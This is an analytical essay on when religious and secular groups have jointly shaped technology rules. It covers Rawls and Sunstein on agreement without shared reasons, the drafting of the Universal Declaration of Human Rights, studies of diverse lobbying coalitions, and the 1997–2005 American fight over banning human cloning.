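# When Religious and Secular Communities Have Cooperated on Governing Technology, and What It Means for AI Safety

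## What separates the communities and what counts as cooperation

Religious and secular communities sometimes want the same restriction on a technology while holding contradictory beliefs. Research on human embryos is an example. A Catholic who follows the Church's teaching believes that an embryo is owed the respect due to a person from conception, and so wants the law to restrict experiments that destroy embryos. An atheist may believe that an embryo a few days old, with no nervous system, has no interests that anyone could harm. The atheist may still want a limit, perhaps because a nervous system begins to form later or because the public would stop trusting a science without limits. The Catholic would think these reasons overlook the wrong done to the embryo. Both could still vote for a bill that stops the research at a fixed stage, even if the Catholic would prefer that it never took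 place.

Similar pairings have appeared in disputes over human cloning, gene patents, climate policy and weapons. More recently, churches and humanist associations have begun to work with AI safety groups, whose main aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

### The communities and their dispute

A worldview community is a group whose members share basic beliefs about what exists and why things matter, such as a church or a humanist association. The political philosopher John Rawls (1987) used "community" in nearly this sense in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, for an association "whose unity rests on a comprehensive conception of the good". Rawls calls a conception comprehensive when it covers what is valuable in life and what makes a good character, and so guides much of a person's conduct. An AI safety group does not obviously qualify as a worldview community, because its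 members share an aim but may disagree about everything else.

Technology governance means the rules on what people may build, study, sell or use, and the bodies that make and enforce them. The rules include statutes, treaties and the conditions that public funders attach to research grants.

Much of the conflict between worldview communities over technology is about moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Most people grant some moral status to a dog and none to a laptop, but they disagree about embryos, and some now disagree about AI systems. These disagreements are hard to settle by bargaining, because someone who believes that an embryo has the full status of a person will not treat its destruction as just one harm to weigh among others.

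The word "humanist" is also ambiguous. It can mean someone who belongs to an association of non-religious people with an explicit ethical programme, such as the members of Humanists International. It can also mean anyone, religious or not, who argues from human dignity. The jurist Vega Gutiérrez uses this wider sense in writing of a "new humanism" in the cultural work of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Both kinds of humanist were prominent in UNESCO's early history. Julian Huxley, its first director-general, later presided over the founding congress of what is now Humanists International. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who led his country's delegation, called his own political thought "integral humanism". When a humanist signs a statement about technology, the signature is evidence of non-religious participation only if the signatory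 is a humanist in Huxley's sense.

### Three kinds of agreement

Rawls wanted to know how a democracy can stay stable when its citizens will never agree about religion or the purpose of life. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each side affirms the same principles for moral reasons drawn from its own worldview. In his model case, a religious believer supports basic liberties because their understanding of faith requires toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them as part of a whole philosophy of freedom, and a third citizen finds them sufficient without any wider doctrine.

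Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce kept only while the balance of power makes it useful to each side. The typical example is a treaty between two rival states, drafted so that neither gains by breaking it. Both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century were in this position. Each faith held that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so toleration could last only until one of them became dominant. One test of the difference is whether a party would still support the arrangement if it could impose its first choice.

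Rawls devised the test for the basic framework of a constitution. Applying it to a rule about laboratories stretches his theory, but the question still makes sense. A Catholic majority in parliament would probably replace the limit on embryo research with a ban, so for Catholics the limit is a modus vivendi. The atheist who cares about the nervous system would keep the limit whoever held power.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a particular outcome but not on the theory behind it. Rawls was mostly interested in the reverse, where people share abstract principles but disagree about cases. For example, people can support the same statute protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems need the species,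 or because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

The United States Sentencing Commission agreed on guidelines without agreeing on a theory of punishment. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they had no evidence linking small differences in punishment to deterrence, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein thought such agreements also make losing easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". For instance, a court could uphold abortion rights without denying that the fetus is a human being.

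In 1994 Sunstein could point to judges who wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion, for reasons as different as respect for precedent, women's equality and privacy. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022, after its membership had changed. Opponents who had never joined the agreement to keep the ruling outvoted those who had, so it could be overturned without its supporters falling out with one another.

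A shift in power is only one of the things that can undo an agreement. A modus vivendi fails when one side gains the upper hand, and an overlapping consensus should survive that. An incompletely theorized agreement depends on whether each party's own reason still supports the same outcome. If chemists learned to make every useful plant compound from scratch, people who protected species for the sake of medicines would lose that reason, but people who believed in duties to nature would still support protection. An atheist who supported an embryo limit only to keep public trust would have no reason to defend it once the public stopped worrying. Sunstein counted this openness to new facts as a merit because it lets the law change as moral opinion does, but it is a weakness for a campaigner who wants a permanent prohibition.

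An overlapping consensus can instead fail because the parties disagree about how to weigh evidence. Rawls held that without agreement on this, agreement on principles is "not an effective agreement at all." Two communities may both affirm that no company should expose the public to grave danger, but if they cannot agree on what would show that a given machine is dangerous, they will not be able to turn that principle into a rule.

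Rawls conjectured that people who accept a truce can also come to support it on principle. In his account, Europeans first accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and over generations came to value it for itself. He thought this could happen because most people hold their doctrines loosely enough to support an institution without asking whether it follows from their creed, and because long cooperation builds trust. Such a change needs more time than most campaigns over a technology have.

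### Maritain and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Maritain gave the best-known description of agreement without shared reasons. In 1951, three years after the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he asked how people from "antagonistic schools of thought" could have produced a common list. In a passage quoted in Elinor Gardner's *Nature and Rights*, he answered that they had no shared picture of the world but did share "the same set of convictions concerning action". He illustrated this with a story, retold in Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, about a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. The participants replied that they agreed on the rights provided nobody asked them why.

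Gardner explains that Maritain believed human rights make sense only on the basis of natural law, a moral order rooted in human nature, and that a consistent materialist ought to regard them as superstition. He thought materialists could still affirm these rights because people know the basic precepts of natural law by inclination before they reason about them. A reviewer in The Spectator's *Man and Society* (1944) had already noticed that Maritain welcomed atheists who shared his political conclusions, though they might have reached them in the wrong way.

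Maritain's account makes the Declaration look like an incompletely theorized agreement. Gardner, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, disputes this description. Gardner argues that a practical conclusion tells someone what to do in a particular situation, while a right to free speech is a general principle. People who accept the principle still have to argue about what to do, and their underlying disagreement then returns. For example, Planned Parenthood has claimed abortion as a human right, while its opponents claim that abortion violates the human rights of the unborn. Article 26 of the Declaration calls for education that promotes tolerance and also gives parents the prior right to choose their children's education, but it doesn't settle what happens when parents choose an education that teaches intolerance.

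Gardner is right about most of the Declaration. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, which make constitutions possible, from agreements on particular practices, and the Declaration consists mostly of the first kind. But one of Gardner's own examples shows a limit to the criticism. Nazi doctors experimented on people against their will, and the drafters responded with a broad ban on torture and "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". People can dispute whether that phrase covers tear gas or spanking a child. A ban on medical experiments on unwilling subjects would have been far easier to apply, and applying it would not require a shared theory of human nature. Communities that disagree about fundamentals therefore have reason to prefer narrow prohibitions.

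The vote fits an overlapping consensus only in part. Of the 58 member states, 48 voted in favour, none voted against, eight abstained and two were absent, according to Malay Mail (2023). The reference publisher EBSCO gives the reasons for the abstentions: South Africa objected to the provisions on racial discrimination, Saudi Arabia to those on women and on changing one's religion, and the Soviet bloc was dissatisfied over economic and social rights. Objections like Saudi Arabia's continued after the vote. WABE's *Boundlessly Idealistic, Universal Declaration Of Human Rights Is Still Resisted* places the most significant later resistance in the Islamic world, over marriage, family and religious freedom. The Declaration did not legally bind the governments that voted for it. They gave up little by supporting it, so their votes are poor evidence of what they would have done if support had required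 sacrifices.

Diplomats and officials wrote the text, not philosophers, and a committee of the General Assembly spent 81 meetings on their draft. UNESCO did try to supply a philosophical basis. Jacques Havet (1947), in *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, told Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN Commission on Human Rights, that UNESCO had sent a questionnaire to about 150 philosophers and received about 70 replies. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, writing in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), puts the replies at around sixty. The Commission reacted to the resulting report with confusion and some anger, since most of its members had not known of the survey. In a closed session in December 1947, it voted eight to four, with one abstention, not to distribute the report to member states or use it in the drafting. Gardner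 credits Maritain with a role in the writing, but the historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, says that Maritain was not directly involved. Maritain's account explains how such an agreement is possible, but it is a poor guide to how this one came about.

### Zones of agreement, coalitions and settlements

The parties can agree on a shared list or a shared limit only if each of them prefers it to having no new rule. The zone of agreement is the set of proposals that meet this condition. A proposal is in the zone for a Catholic and an atheist if both prefer it to existing law, even if it is neither one's favourite and they prefer it for different reasons.

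The zone depends heavily on *q*. If the law permits all embryo research, a limit may lie inside the zone. But if the law already bans the research, the same limit would loosen the ban, and the Catholic would rather keep *q*. A Catholic who reads the limit as the state's approval of everything before the cut-off may also prefer a law that doesn't mention the research.

Such a zone can produce two kinds of cooperation. In a coalition, the members want the same thing from somebody else, usually a legislature, and campaign for it together. In a settlement, opponents make concessions to each other to end or contain a dispute. A Catholic and an atheist who lobby for a ban on cloned babies form a coalition. If they negotiate over how long scientists may grow an embryo, they are working on a settlement. The 14-day rule for embryo research came out of that kind of dispute. A coalition can dissolve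 without harm once it has won, but a settlement has to hold for as long as the opponents remain opponents, which makes Rawls's question about power much more pressing. Studies of lobbying coalitions are more useful for understanding joint campaigns than settlements.

### Measuring success

Four levels of success are worth separating:

1. **Joint statement.** Representatives of different worldview communities put their names to the same text.
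2. **Joint campaign.** They commit staff, money or reputation to winning a named measure together.
3. **Adopted rule.** A body with the authority to do so enacts the measure in binding form.
4. **Rule that survives challenge.** The measure stays in force after a serious attempt to repeal or evade it, or after a change of government or technology that gave people a reason to try.

On this scale, the Universal Declaration counts as a joint statement, since binding treaties on the same rights followed only in 1966. An old rule that nobody has attacked stays at the third level, because it may have survived only because nobody cared about it. A rule can also reach the fourth level without the coalition deserving credit, if the legislature would have passed it anyway.

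That last difficulty affects every case, because nobody can rerun a vote without the churches or the humanists. The documented cases are also few and come from different decades, countries and kinds of institution, so a pattern that appears in four of them may be a coincidence.

The historical record also over-represents successes, as the UNESCO survey shows. UNESCO's *Human Rights* (1949) printed thirty of the replies. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* reports 22 more from the archives, along with a set of reasoned refusals to take part. One came from Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the world was "finished with the era of passing general resolutions". Half a century later, scholars rediscovered the 1949 volume and cited the survey as proof that every culture shares the principles of human rights, a conclusion that Goodale calls implausible.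 UNESCO kept its files, but a coalition that broke up after two meetings usually leaves none, so the share of successes among known cases overstates the chances of the next attempt. The most informative cases are those in which similar measures succeeded in one place and failed in another, because more of the background stays the same.

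## Deciding whether a mixed coalition is worth building

Political scientists have studied hundreds of lobbying campaigns, including many that lost, so their samples miss fewer failures than the case histories do. They record whether a coalition joins businesses to charities, or Republicans to Democrats, but rarely what each group believes about God or moral status. Applying their results to churches and humanist associations therefore requires assuming that mixing worldviews works in a similar way.

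### Which beliefs allies have to share

The Advocacy Coalition Framework is one of the most established theories of how political allies find each other. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began developing it in the late 1980s. They assumed that people in politics have limited time and attention, and rely on their existing beliefs to interpret new information. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three layers of these beliefs. Deep core beliefs are about fundamental values and human nature. Hudson's *Deep core beliefs* quotes the political scientist Paul Cairney, who likens a change in them to a religious conversion and considers them too broad to guide detailed policy. Policy core beliefs are about one field, such as whether the state should restrict embryo research at all and who should decide. Secondary beliefs are about means, such as how many days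 a time limit should allow or which agency should inspect laboratories.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that alliances form around policy core beliefs and stay much the same for a decade or so. On this view, a Catholic and an atheist with different deep core beliefs can be allies if both want the state to restrict the research. However, Sabatier saw policy core beliefs as applications of deep core beliefs, so groups whose deep core beliefs conflict will probably agree on only a few policies. Tests of the prediction have produced mixed results. It is still unclear whether allies must share policy core beliefs or only secondary ones, and some researchers think that trust and resources also matter. Allies who agree only on a number of days would have little reason to stay together once a legislature changed the number.

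The framework also includes the "devil shift", a tendency to think opponents more malicious and more powerful than they are. *Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates* (2025) looked for it in a debate over banning gender-affirming care in Arkansas. Each coalition tended to attribute more negative emotions to its opponents, but attributed positive and negative emotions about equally to its allies. A group considering an old opponent as a partner will reject a workable alliance if it exaggerates the opponent's malice, but will expect too much from the alliance if it exaggerates the opponent's power.

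### What brings unlike groups together

Shared threats often lead unlike groups to ally. *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (Van Dyke 2003) studies protests at American colleges between 1930 and 1990 and finds that local threats tended to produce alliances within a single movement, while threats to several constituencies at once brought different movements together. Weakness also leads lobbyists to form coalitions. *United in fear* (Hanegraaff and Pritoni 2019) asks whether coalitions are a "weapon of the weak" and compares lobbyists who join them to wolves, which hunt in packs because they lack a lion's strength.

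A threat usually affects far more groups than ever work together, and personal ties help to explain which ones do. In their research review *Social Movement Coalitions*, Van Dyke and Bryan Amos (2017) list existing social ties among the main conditions for a coalition, along with compatible ideologies and enough resources. People who belong to both sides are especially useful. Fred Rose (2000) called them bridge builders in *Coalitions across the Class Divide*. A trade unionist who is also an environmentalist, for example, can explain to each group why the other runs its meetings differently. A scientist who is active in a church could do the same.

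In 2002, the National Council of Churches joined secular groups in Win Without War, an American coalition against the invasion of Iraq, which went ahead a few months later. *The Prehistory of a Coalition* (Corrigall-Brown and Meyer, 2010) attributes the coalition's rapid formation to leaders who already knew each other.

*Alliance Building across Social Movements* (Beamish and Luebbers, 2009) examines a coalition against a high-security laboratory in Boston for research on dangerous pathogens. Peace activists feared that the work would feed an arms race in biological weapons, while neighbourhood residents objected to another hazardous site near their homes. The groups also differed by race and class. They stayed together partly because each publicly affirmed the other's cause and took on commitments beyond its own. An incompletely theorized agreement doesn't require that much, and a church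 and a humanist association might not manage it. The laboratory eventually opened despite the coalition's opposition.

If nobody belongs to both sides, an outsider can introduce them. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano) reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and collected 77 tests of what makes a group join a coalition. All three tests of whether third parties help potential allies combine supported the idea, though they date from the 2000s. Eleven of twelve tests supported the claim that weaker groups are more likely to join, but five of seven supported the same claim about stronger groups. One explanation is that a group needs a minimum of staff and money to take part. Support was weaker for the claim that similar groups are more likely to join together, at seven of eleven tests, because groups also form "strange bedfellows" coalitions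 when the situation rewards them.

### Whether mixed coalitions win more

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured whether they got the policies they wanted. On issues that drew many lobbyists, coalitions that combined different economic and social interests had more success than uniform ones. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it could still be modest. On issues that drew few lobbyists, diversity was associated with less success. Junk argues that policymakers fear a backlash more when many groups are watching, so they value evidence of broad support more. Outside pressure also gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their difficulties. When few groups are lobbying, the partners still have those difficulties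 and gain little from their breadth.

The political scientist Geoffrey Miles Lorenz found a related pattern in Congress. His LegBranch article *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* describes an analysis of the public positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die because no committee takes them up, and committees were more likely to take up bills with supporters from many industries and causes. Other things equal, bills with large coalitions did worse than those with small ones, and the link with campaign contributions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lorenz calls the difference that diversity made "substantial" but gives no figure in the article. The difference was larger under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of legislators.

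A bill that reaches committee is still well short of becoming law. Lorenz also counted groups as a coalition if they took the same side on a bill, even if they had never spoken to each other, whereas most of the studies that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed required members to coordinate their activity. Lorenz's result therefore supports separate endorsements from a bishop and a humanist association as much as it supports a joint campaign. Research on state legislation also suggests that letters of support can help, and they take much less effort than a coalition. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that letters from smaller, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee, particularly when the groups differed from one another.

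Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) explains how an alliance might help, though it is a qualitative study and offers no effect size. Phinney studied groups that advocated for poor Americans in the years before the federal welfare reform of 1996. These groups compensated for having little money by working with groups unlike themselves, which brought different resources and could carry information to policymakers. They chose these partners issue by issue.

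A dispute from the same period shows how narrow such cooperation can be. The "family cap" was a proposal to deny extra welfare payments to mothers who had another child while receiving benefits. CNS Maryland's *Family cap unifies abortion debates two sides* (1995) reported that Maryland Right to Life opposed the cap because it would push poor women into abortions, while Planned Parenthood opposed it as government interference in reproductive decisions. Neither group had to change its position on abortion. That September, moderates in the US Senate removed a family cap from the federal welfare bill, and the 1996 law left the choice to the states. The cap's opponents had partly succeeded on that clause, but the wider reform that advocates for the poor had fought became law.

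Other results are less encouraging. Michigan State University's *Special interest groups bipartisan in Congress, MSU scholar finds* reports that Matt Grossmann and a colleague analysed more than 17,000 bills over four years and found no sign that interest group support helped bills pass. Grossmann had expected it to help at least somewhat. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar, 2025) lists several studies that found a positive link between coalitions and success, and several that found no link or a negative one.

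Some of the conflict may come from treating different kinds of diversity as one. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Maxwell School, 2021) summarises Dwidar's earlier work on nearly 350 federal rules, which found that agencies favoured recommendations from organisationally diverse coalitions but not from bipartisan ones. An agency official might see a church and a humanist association as similar membership groups with moral views, and give them little credit for working together. An elected legislator who needs votes from both religious and secular districts has more reason to be impressed.

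### Popular proposals attract diverse backers

Even a strong link between a coalition's diversity and its success would not prove that recruiting unlike partners helps, because a moderate proposal will attract more varied supporters and also pass more easily. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political position of 1,007 bills in Congress and found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. If moderation explains both a bill's diverse coalition and its committee hearing, then recruiting a religious leader to support an extreme bill will not help it advance.

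Causation can also run the other way. In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take its breadth as a sign that it will win. Expected success would then produce the strong, diverse coalition, though a researcher might suppose that the coalition produced the success.

In Lorenz's explanation of the committee results, diversity has a limited causal role. Committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can advance, so they treat diverse support as an early sign that a bill is one of them. A coalition can reveal support that a chair had not noticed. It is much less likely to help if the support does not exist, and chairs who discover that a partner represents almost nobody will give less weight to the next such coalition. Experiments on religious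 messengers assign the messages at random, which makes cause easier to establish, but they measure the opinions of ordinary believers, not the decisions of legislators.

This evidence justifies building an alliance mainly when an issue is already crowded and legislators doubt that a proposal has support outside one camp. It gives little reason to expect an alliance to win over a hostile legislature.

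### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle (1983), describes a different kind of odd alliance. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument to repeat in public, while the bootleggers had money and a reason to use it quietly. The two groups never needed to meet, and Yandle thought that regulations with both kinds of supporter tend to last.

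The bootlegger profits when people break the Sunday liquor law. Two principled groups, by contrast, both want their restriction to work, even if their reasons contradict each other. The left–right alliance against human cloning was mostly of this kind. A principled partner may leave over a moral disagreement, but it has no reason to weaken enforcement.

A self-interested partner can also distort the text of a rule. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how American environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal came to support the same pollution requirement in the 1970s. The requirement in effect made new power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner western coal. This protected the eastern producers' market at great expense, and a simple limit on emissions might have left the air cleaner in some places.

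Real groups often have both kinds of motive. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, note that users of the framework have tended to neglect self-interest, and propose adding "material beliefs" to account for it. In 2018, according to Dwidar, environmental justice groups and oil industry associations jointly opposed a change to the American rules on petrol containing 15 per cent ethanol, and won. Ethanol competes with the oil companies' product, so the environmental groups had good reason to read any draft from their partners closely, even if their own objections were sound.

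### What an alliance costs

The most serious drawback of a mixed coalition is that its members may settle for a weaker aim. In 2008 some American opponents of abortion began working with supporters of abortion rights to reduce the number of abortions by helping pregnant women. One of them, the Catholic law professor Douglas Kmiec, argued that the strategy of legal challenges had "failed and failed over decades" (Catholic News Agency, 2008). Fourteen years later the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. An opponent of abortion who had given up the legal fight for the sake of the alliance would have abandoned the strategy that later succeeded, though Kmiec may have been right about its prospects in 2008, and helping women was worthwhile in any case. Such alliances can also raise suspicion. The agency reported that one of the new partners, the think tank Third Way, had made plans to marginalise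 those who wanted to outlaw abortion.

Groups often fear that members will leave if they see their leaders working with opponents. Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues (2026), in *The Logic of Brokerage*, tested a version of this fear by surveying about 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries. Some 42 per cent networked at least once a year with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, groups whose members had more influence over policy positions were no less likely to do so. Citizen groups, however, did it less than business associations. The researchers think this is because citizen groups depend more on their public reputation. Amnesty International's supporters, for example, would be unlikely to forgive it for cooperating with an arms manufacturer. Churches and humanist associations are more like Amnesty than like a trade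 association. The survey recorded contacts but not resignations, so the number of members lost, if any, is still unknown.

Existing allies can be harder to placate than members. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson says that American interest groups have sorted themselves into partisan teams since the 1990s, partly by taking positions on issues outside their own field. Crosson thinks cross-party coalitions are as effective as ever but harder to assemble. Crosson had heard of groups hiding such work from their members, and of parties warning a group that its main issue would suffer if it kept helping the other side. These accounts are anecdotal, but the pressure should be greatest on issues that a party treats as its own, so a mixed coalition should be easier to build around a technology that neither party has claimed yet.

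Joint work also takes staff time and makes it harder for any one group to claim credit, which matters to organisations that depend on donations. Dwidar notes that coalitions are most likely to break when partners clash over ideology, priorities or lobbying style. A church that prefers private talks with government ministers may find a partner's street protest as hard to accept as its atheism.

### Questions to answer before committing

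- Which sentence of law do both groups want? Each should write down the wording it would accept and the changes that would make it prefer existing law. If the two can agree only on a value such as dignity, they have the basis for a statement but not yet for a campaign.
- Who doubts the proposal, and would this partner change their minds? The answer should be a named committee chair, minister or official. If nobody else is lobbying on the issue, a small and uniform group may do better.
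- Would separate letters achieve the same thing? They commit neither group to the other's tactics, and either can stop at any time.
- Does anyone already belong to both groups, or have the trust of both? Without such a person, the first months will go on introductions, which is a poor use of time if the vote is near.
- What would the partner gain if the rule passed and then failed at its purpose? A partner that would be content with that result should not draft the enforcement clauses.
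- Which members and older allies will object, and has anyone asked them? It is better for them to hear of the alliance from their own leaders than from a newspaper.
- What would make each side leave? The partners should settle in advance what happens if one of them gets the chance to win its first choice alone.

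## Choosing a proposal both sides prefer to no rule: human cloning, 1997–2005

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Hardly anyone in American politics wanted a laboratory to clone a human being. National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001) reports a Gallup poll from May 2001 in which 89 per cent of respondents opposed human cloning. By the end of 2005, Congress had still not passed a ban.

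The difficulty arises because reproductive cloning and research cloning begin with the same technique. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, puts in the nucleus of a body cell and prompts the egg to divide, producing an embryo with almost the same genes as the cell's donor. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a womb to produce a child. In research cloning, a scientist would keep it in a dish for a few days and then take it apart for its stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. A legislature that wants to prevent cloned babies can therefore ban creating cloned embryos, which stops both practices, or ban only transferring them to a womb.

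### Different reasons for one bill

In 2001, Representatives Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a ban on making cloned embryos for any purpose. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, proposed to ban reproductive cloning but leave research cloning legal. Witnesses for and against both bills testified at the same U.S. House hearing that June.

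Richard Doerflinger, speaking for the Catholic bishops, argued that cloning turns a child into a product, manufactured to someone else's specifications. In animal trials, 95 to 99 per cent of cloned embryos had died, and a law that allowed the research but forbade any birth would raise the death rate to 100 per cent. Such a law would also create, for the first time in American history, a class of human embryos that it was a crime not to destroy.

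Judy Norsigian, who supported legal abortion, backed the same bill. She directed the Boston Women's Health Book Collective, which produced the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. She did not object in principle to embryo research, but thought nobody could perfect human cloning without mass experiments on women and children. She also thought that once laboratories held cloned embryos, a ban on using them for pregnancies would be almost impossible to enforce. Other feminists worried more about the supply of eggs. Researchers need many of them, and these feminists feared that a market would tempt women to undergo hormone treatment and surgery for money.

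The biologist Stuart Newman testified for the Council for Responsible Genetics, a left-leaning group that supported abortion rights. Scientists, feminists and community activists had founded it in the 1970s. Newman feared that cloned embryos would lead to genetically designed children and a new eugenics. *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows* (Weiss, 2002), in The Washington Post, reported that environmentalists shared this fear, but the welfare of embryos was not among their concerns. They had spent decades fighting experts who promised that pesticides and nuclear power were safe, and they expected the same false confidence about human genes.

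Religious and secular positions on cloning did not always follow positions on abortion. The United Methodist Church, which supported abortion rights, opposed the "commercialization of human life". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama told the hearing that he was fairly agnostic about abortion, but that an embryo was more than an ordinary cell because it could become a human being. Orrin Hatch, a Mormon senator who opposed abortion, endorsed research cloning in April 2002.

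This was an incompletely theorized agreement, and some of the reasons behind it were easier to address than others. Weiss pointed out that cloning and genetic enhancement are separate technologies, so Congress could have banned enhancement without restricting cloning. That law would have removed an environmentalist's main reason for opposing research cloning. Norsigian would have had less reason to worry about enforcement if a regulator could track every embryo from creation to destruction. No regulator could have resolved Doerflinger's objection, because he objected to the research itself.

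### The House vote

*Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001) reported that the allies lobbied together that July. On 31 July the House rejected Greenwood's substitute proposal by 249 votes to 178 (*Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*, 2001). It then passed the Weldon bill by 265 to 162, with the support of 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents. The bill set a ten-year prison sentence and a $1 million penalty for cloning a human embryo, and banned the import of cloned embryos and products made from them.

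The left-of-centre groups could take credit for a few of those votes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* (2002), 21 of the bill's supporters had voted for abortion rights at least three-quarters of the time, by a leading abortion-rights organisation's count. The bill would have passed by 244 to 183 even if all 21 had voted against it. The unlikely allies were therefore not needed in the House, but they mattered for the Senate, where Democrats held a narrow majority and a similar bill had failed in 1998.

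### Anti-abortion groups step back

In August 2001, National Journal wrote that the left and the right were unlikely even to stand near each other at a press conference. In November, a Massachusetts company announced that it had made cloned human embryos, which had died quickly. Within hours, abortion opponents, abortion-rights supporters and environmentalists stood beside Senator Sam Brownback to denounce the work. Brownback, a Kansas Republican, was sponsoring the Senate version of the Weldon bill.

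The anti-abortion organisations were at the centre of this coalition and paid for much of it. The National Right to Life Committee (NRLC) spent $418,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2001 and had devoted up to a third of its public policy budget that year to cloning and stem cells, according to National Journal's *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001). Friends of the Earth had set aside at most $100,000 for human biotechnology.

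By the following spring the NRLC and similar groups were playing down their role in public. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) describes three camps that coordinated by e-mail and in small meetings. The first consisted of anti-abortion organisations. The second, led by the conservative editor William Kristol, warned about designer babies and pointed to treatments that did not require cloning. The third consisted of left-of-centre groups with only a handful of lobbyists, who warned liberal Democrats about "marketplace eugenics". Doerflinger welcomed these groups because their argument "does not rely on the pro-life argument".

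This arrangement let a Democrat who supported abortion rights hear the case from Norsigian without appearing to give in to the NRLC, and Norsigian did not have to share a platform with the NRLC every week. It also fits the finding that legislators value diverse support as a sign that a bill can win votes beyond one camp. But it depended on the new allies wanting the bill, and many of them wanted something milder.

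### Two statements with different demands

In January 2002 a statement by 68 people, most of them on the left, attracted national attention. It was circulated by Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology who had earlier recruited religious leaders to oppose gene patents. The *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*, as printed in The Nation, supported "legislation to prohibit the cloning of human embryos", whether for experiments or for birth. The signatories acknowledged that they might differ about "reproductive issues". They objected to a market in women's eggs, patents on cloned embryos and commercial eugenics.

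The signatories had different worldviews as well as different causes. They included the novelist Norman Mailer, the director of the Abortion Access Project, a Harvard professor of divinity, and the editors of the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* and the Jewish magazine *Tikkun*. Another was Wesley J. Smith, whose article *Strange Clonefellows* presented the signatories as "leftist activists" without mentioning that he had signed too.

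About 100 people signed a different letter in March. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (2002) asked for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium, or temporary halt, on research cloning. The signatories wanted time to investigate alternatives and set up a system of regulation, and they presented the moratorium as a middle ground between a permanent ban and no restriction. Friends of the Earth's *National Environmental Leaders' Letter to the U.S. Senate* (2002) had asked for the same combination in February.

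Few of the famous organisations named on the March letter had endorsed it. Asterisks marked those that had, and there were only six when the letter came out, including Friends of the Earth and Norsigian's collective. An officer of the Sierra Club and the director of Greenpeace USA signed as individuals. They had no mandate to commit their organisations, so a senator would have been wrong to read the letter as the environmental movement's position.

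### The charge that the right used the left

The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* accused the right of exploiting these signatures. It found that several people on Rifkin's list had not understood what they were supporting, and two could not remember signing. The historian Howard Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then expressed regret. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, had misread the statement and since signed a petition in defence of research cloning. *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021), from Rifkin's foundation, FET, gives the number of signatories as 64 and leaves Young off the list.

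The March letter lost supporters too, though its demands were milder. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew because opponents of abortion had "misused the petition for their own purposes". Michael Walzer, an editor of the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, decided the letter had brought its signatories too close to Brownback. Walzer had understood the letter, however, and said that academics have a right to enter politics "and even to make mistakes".

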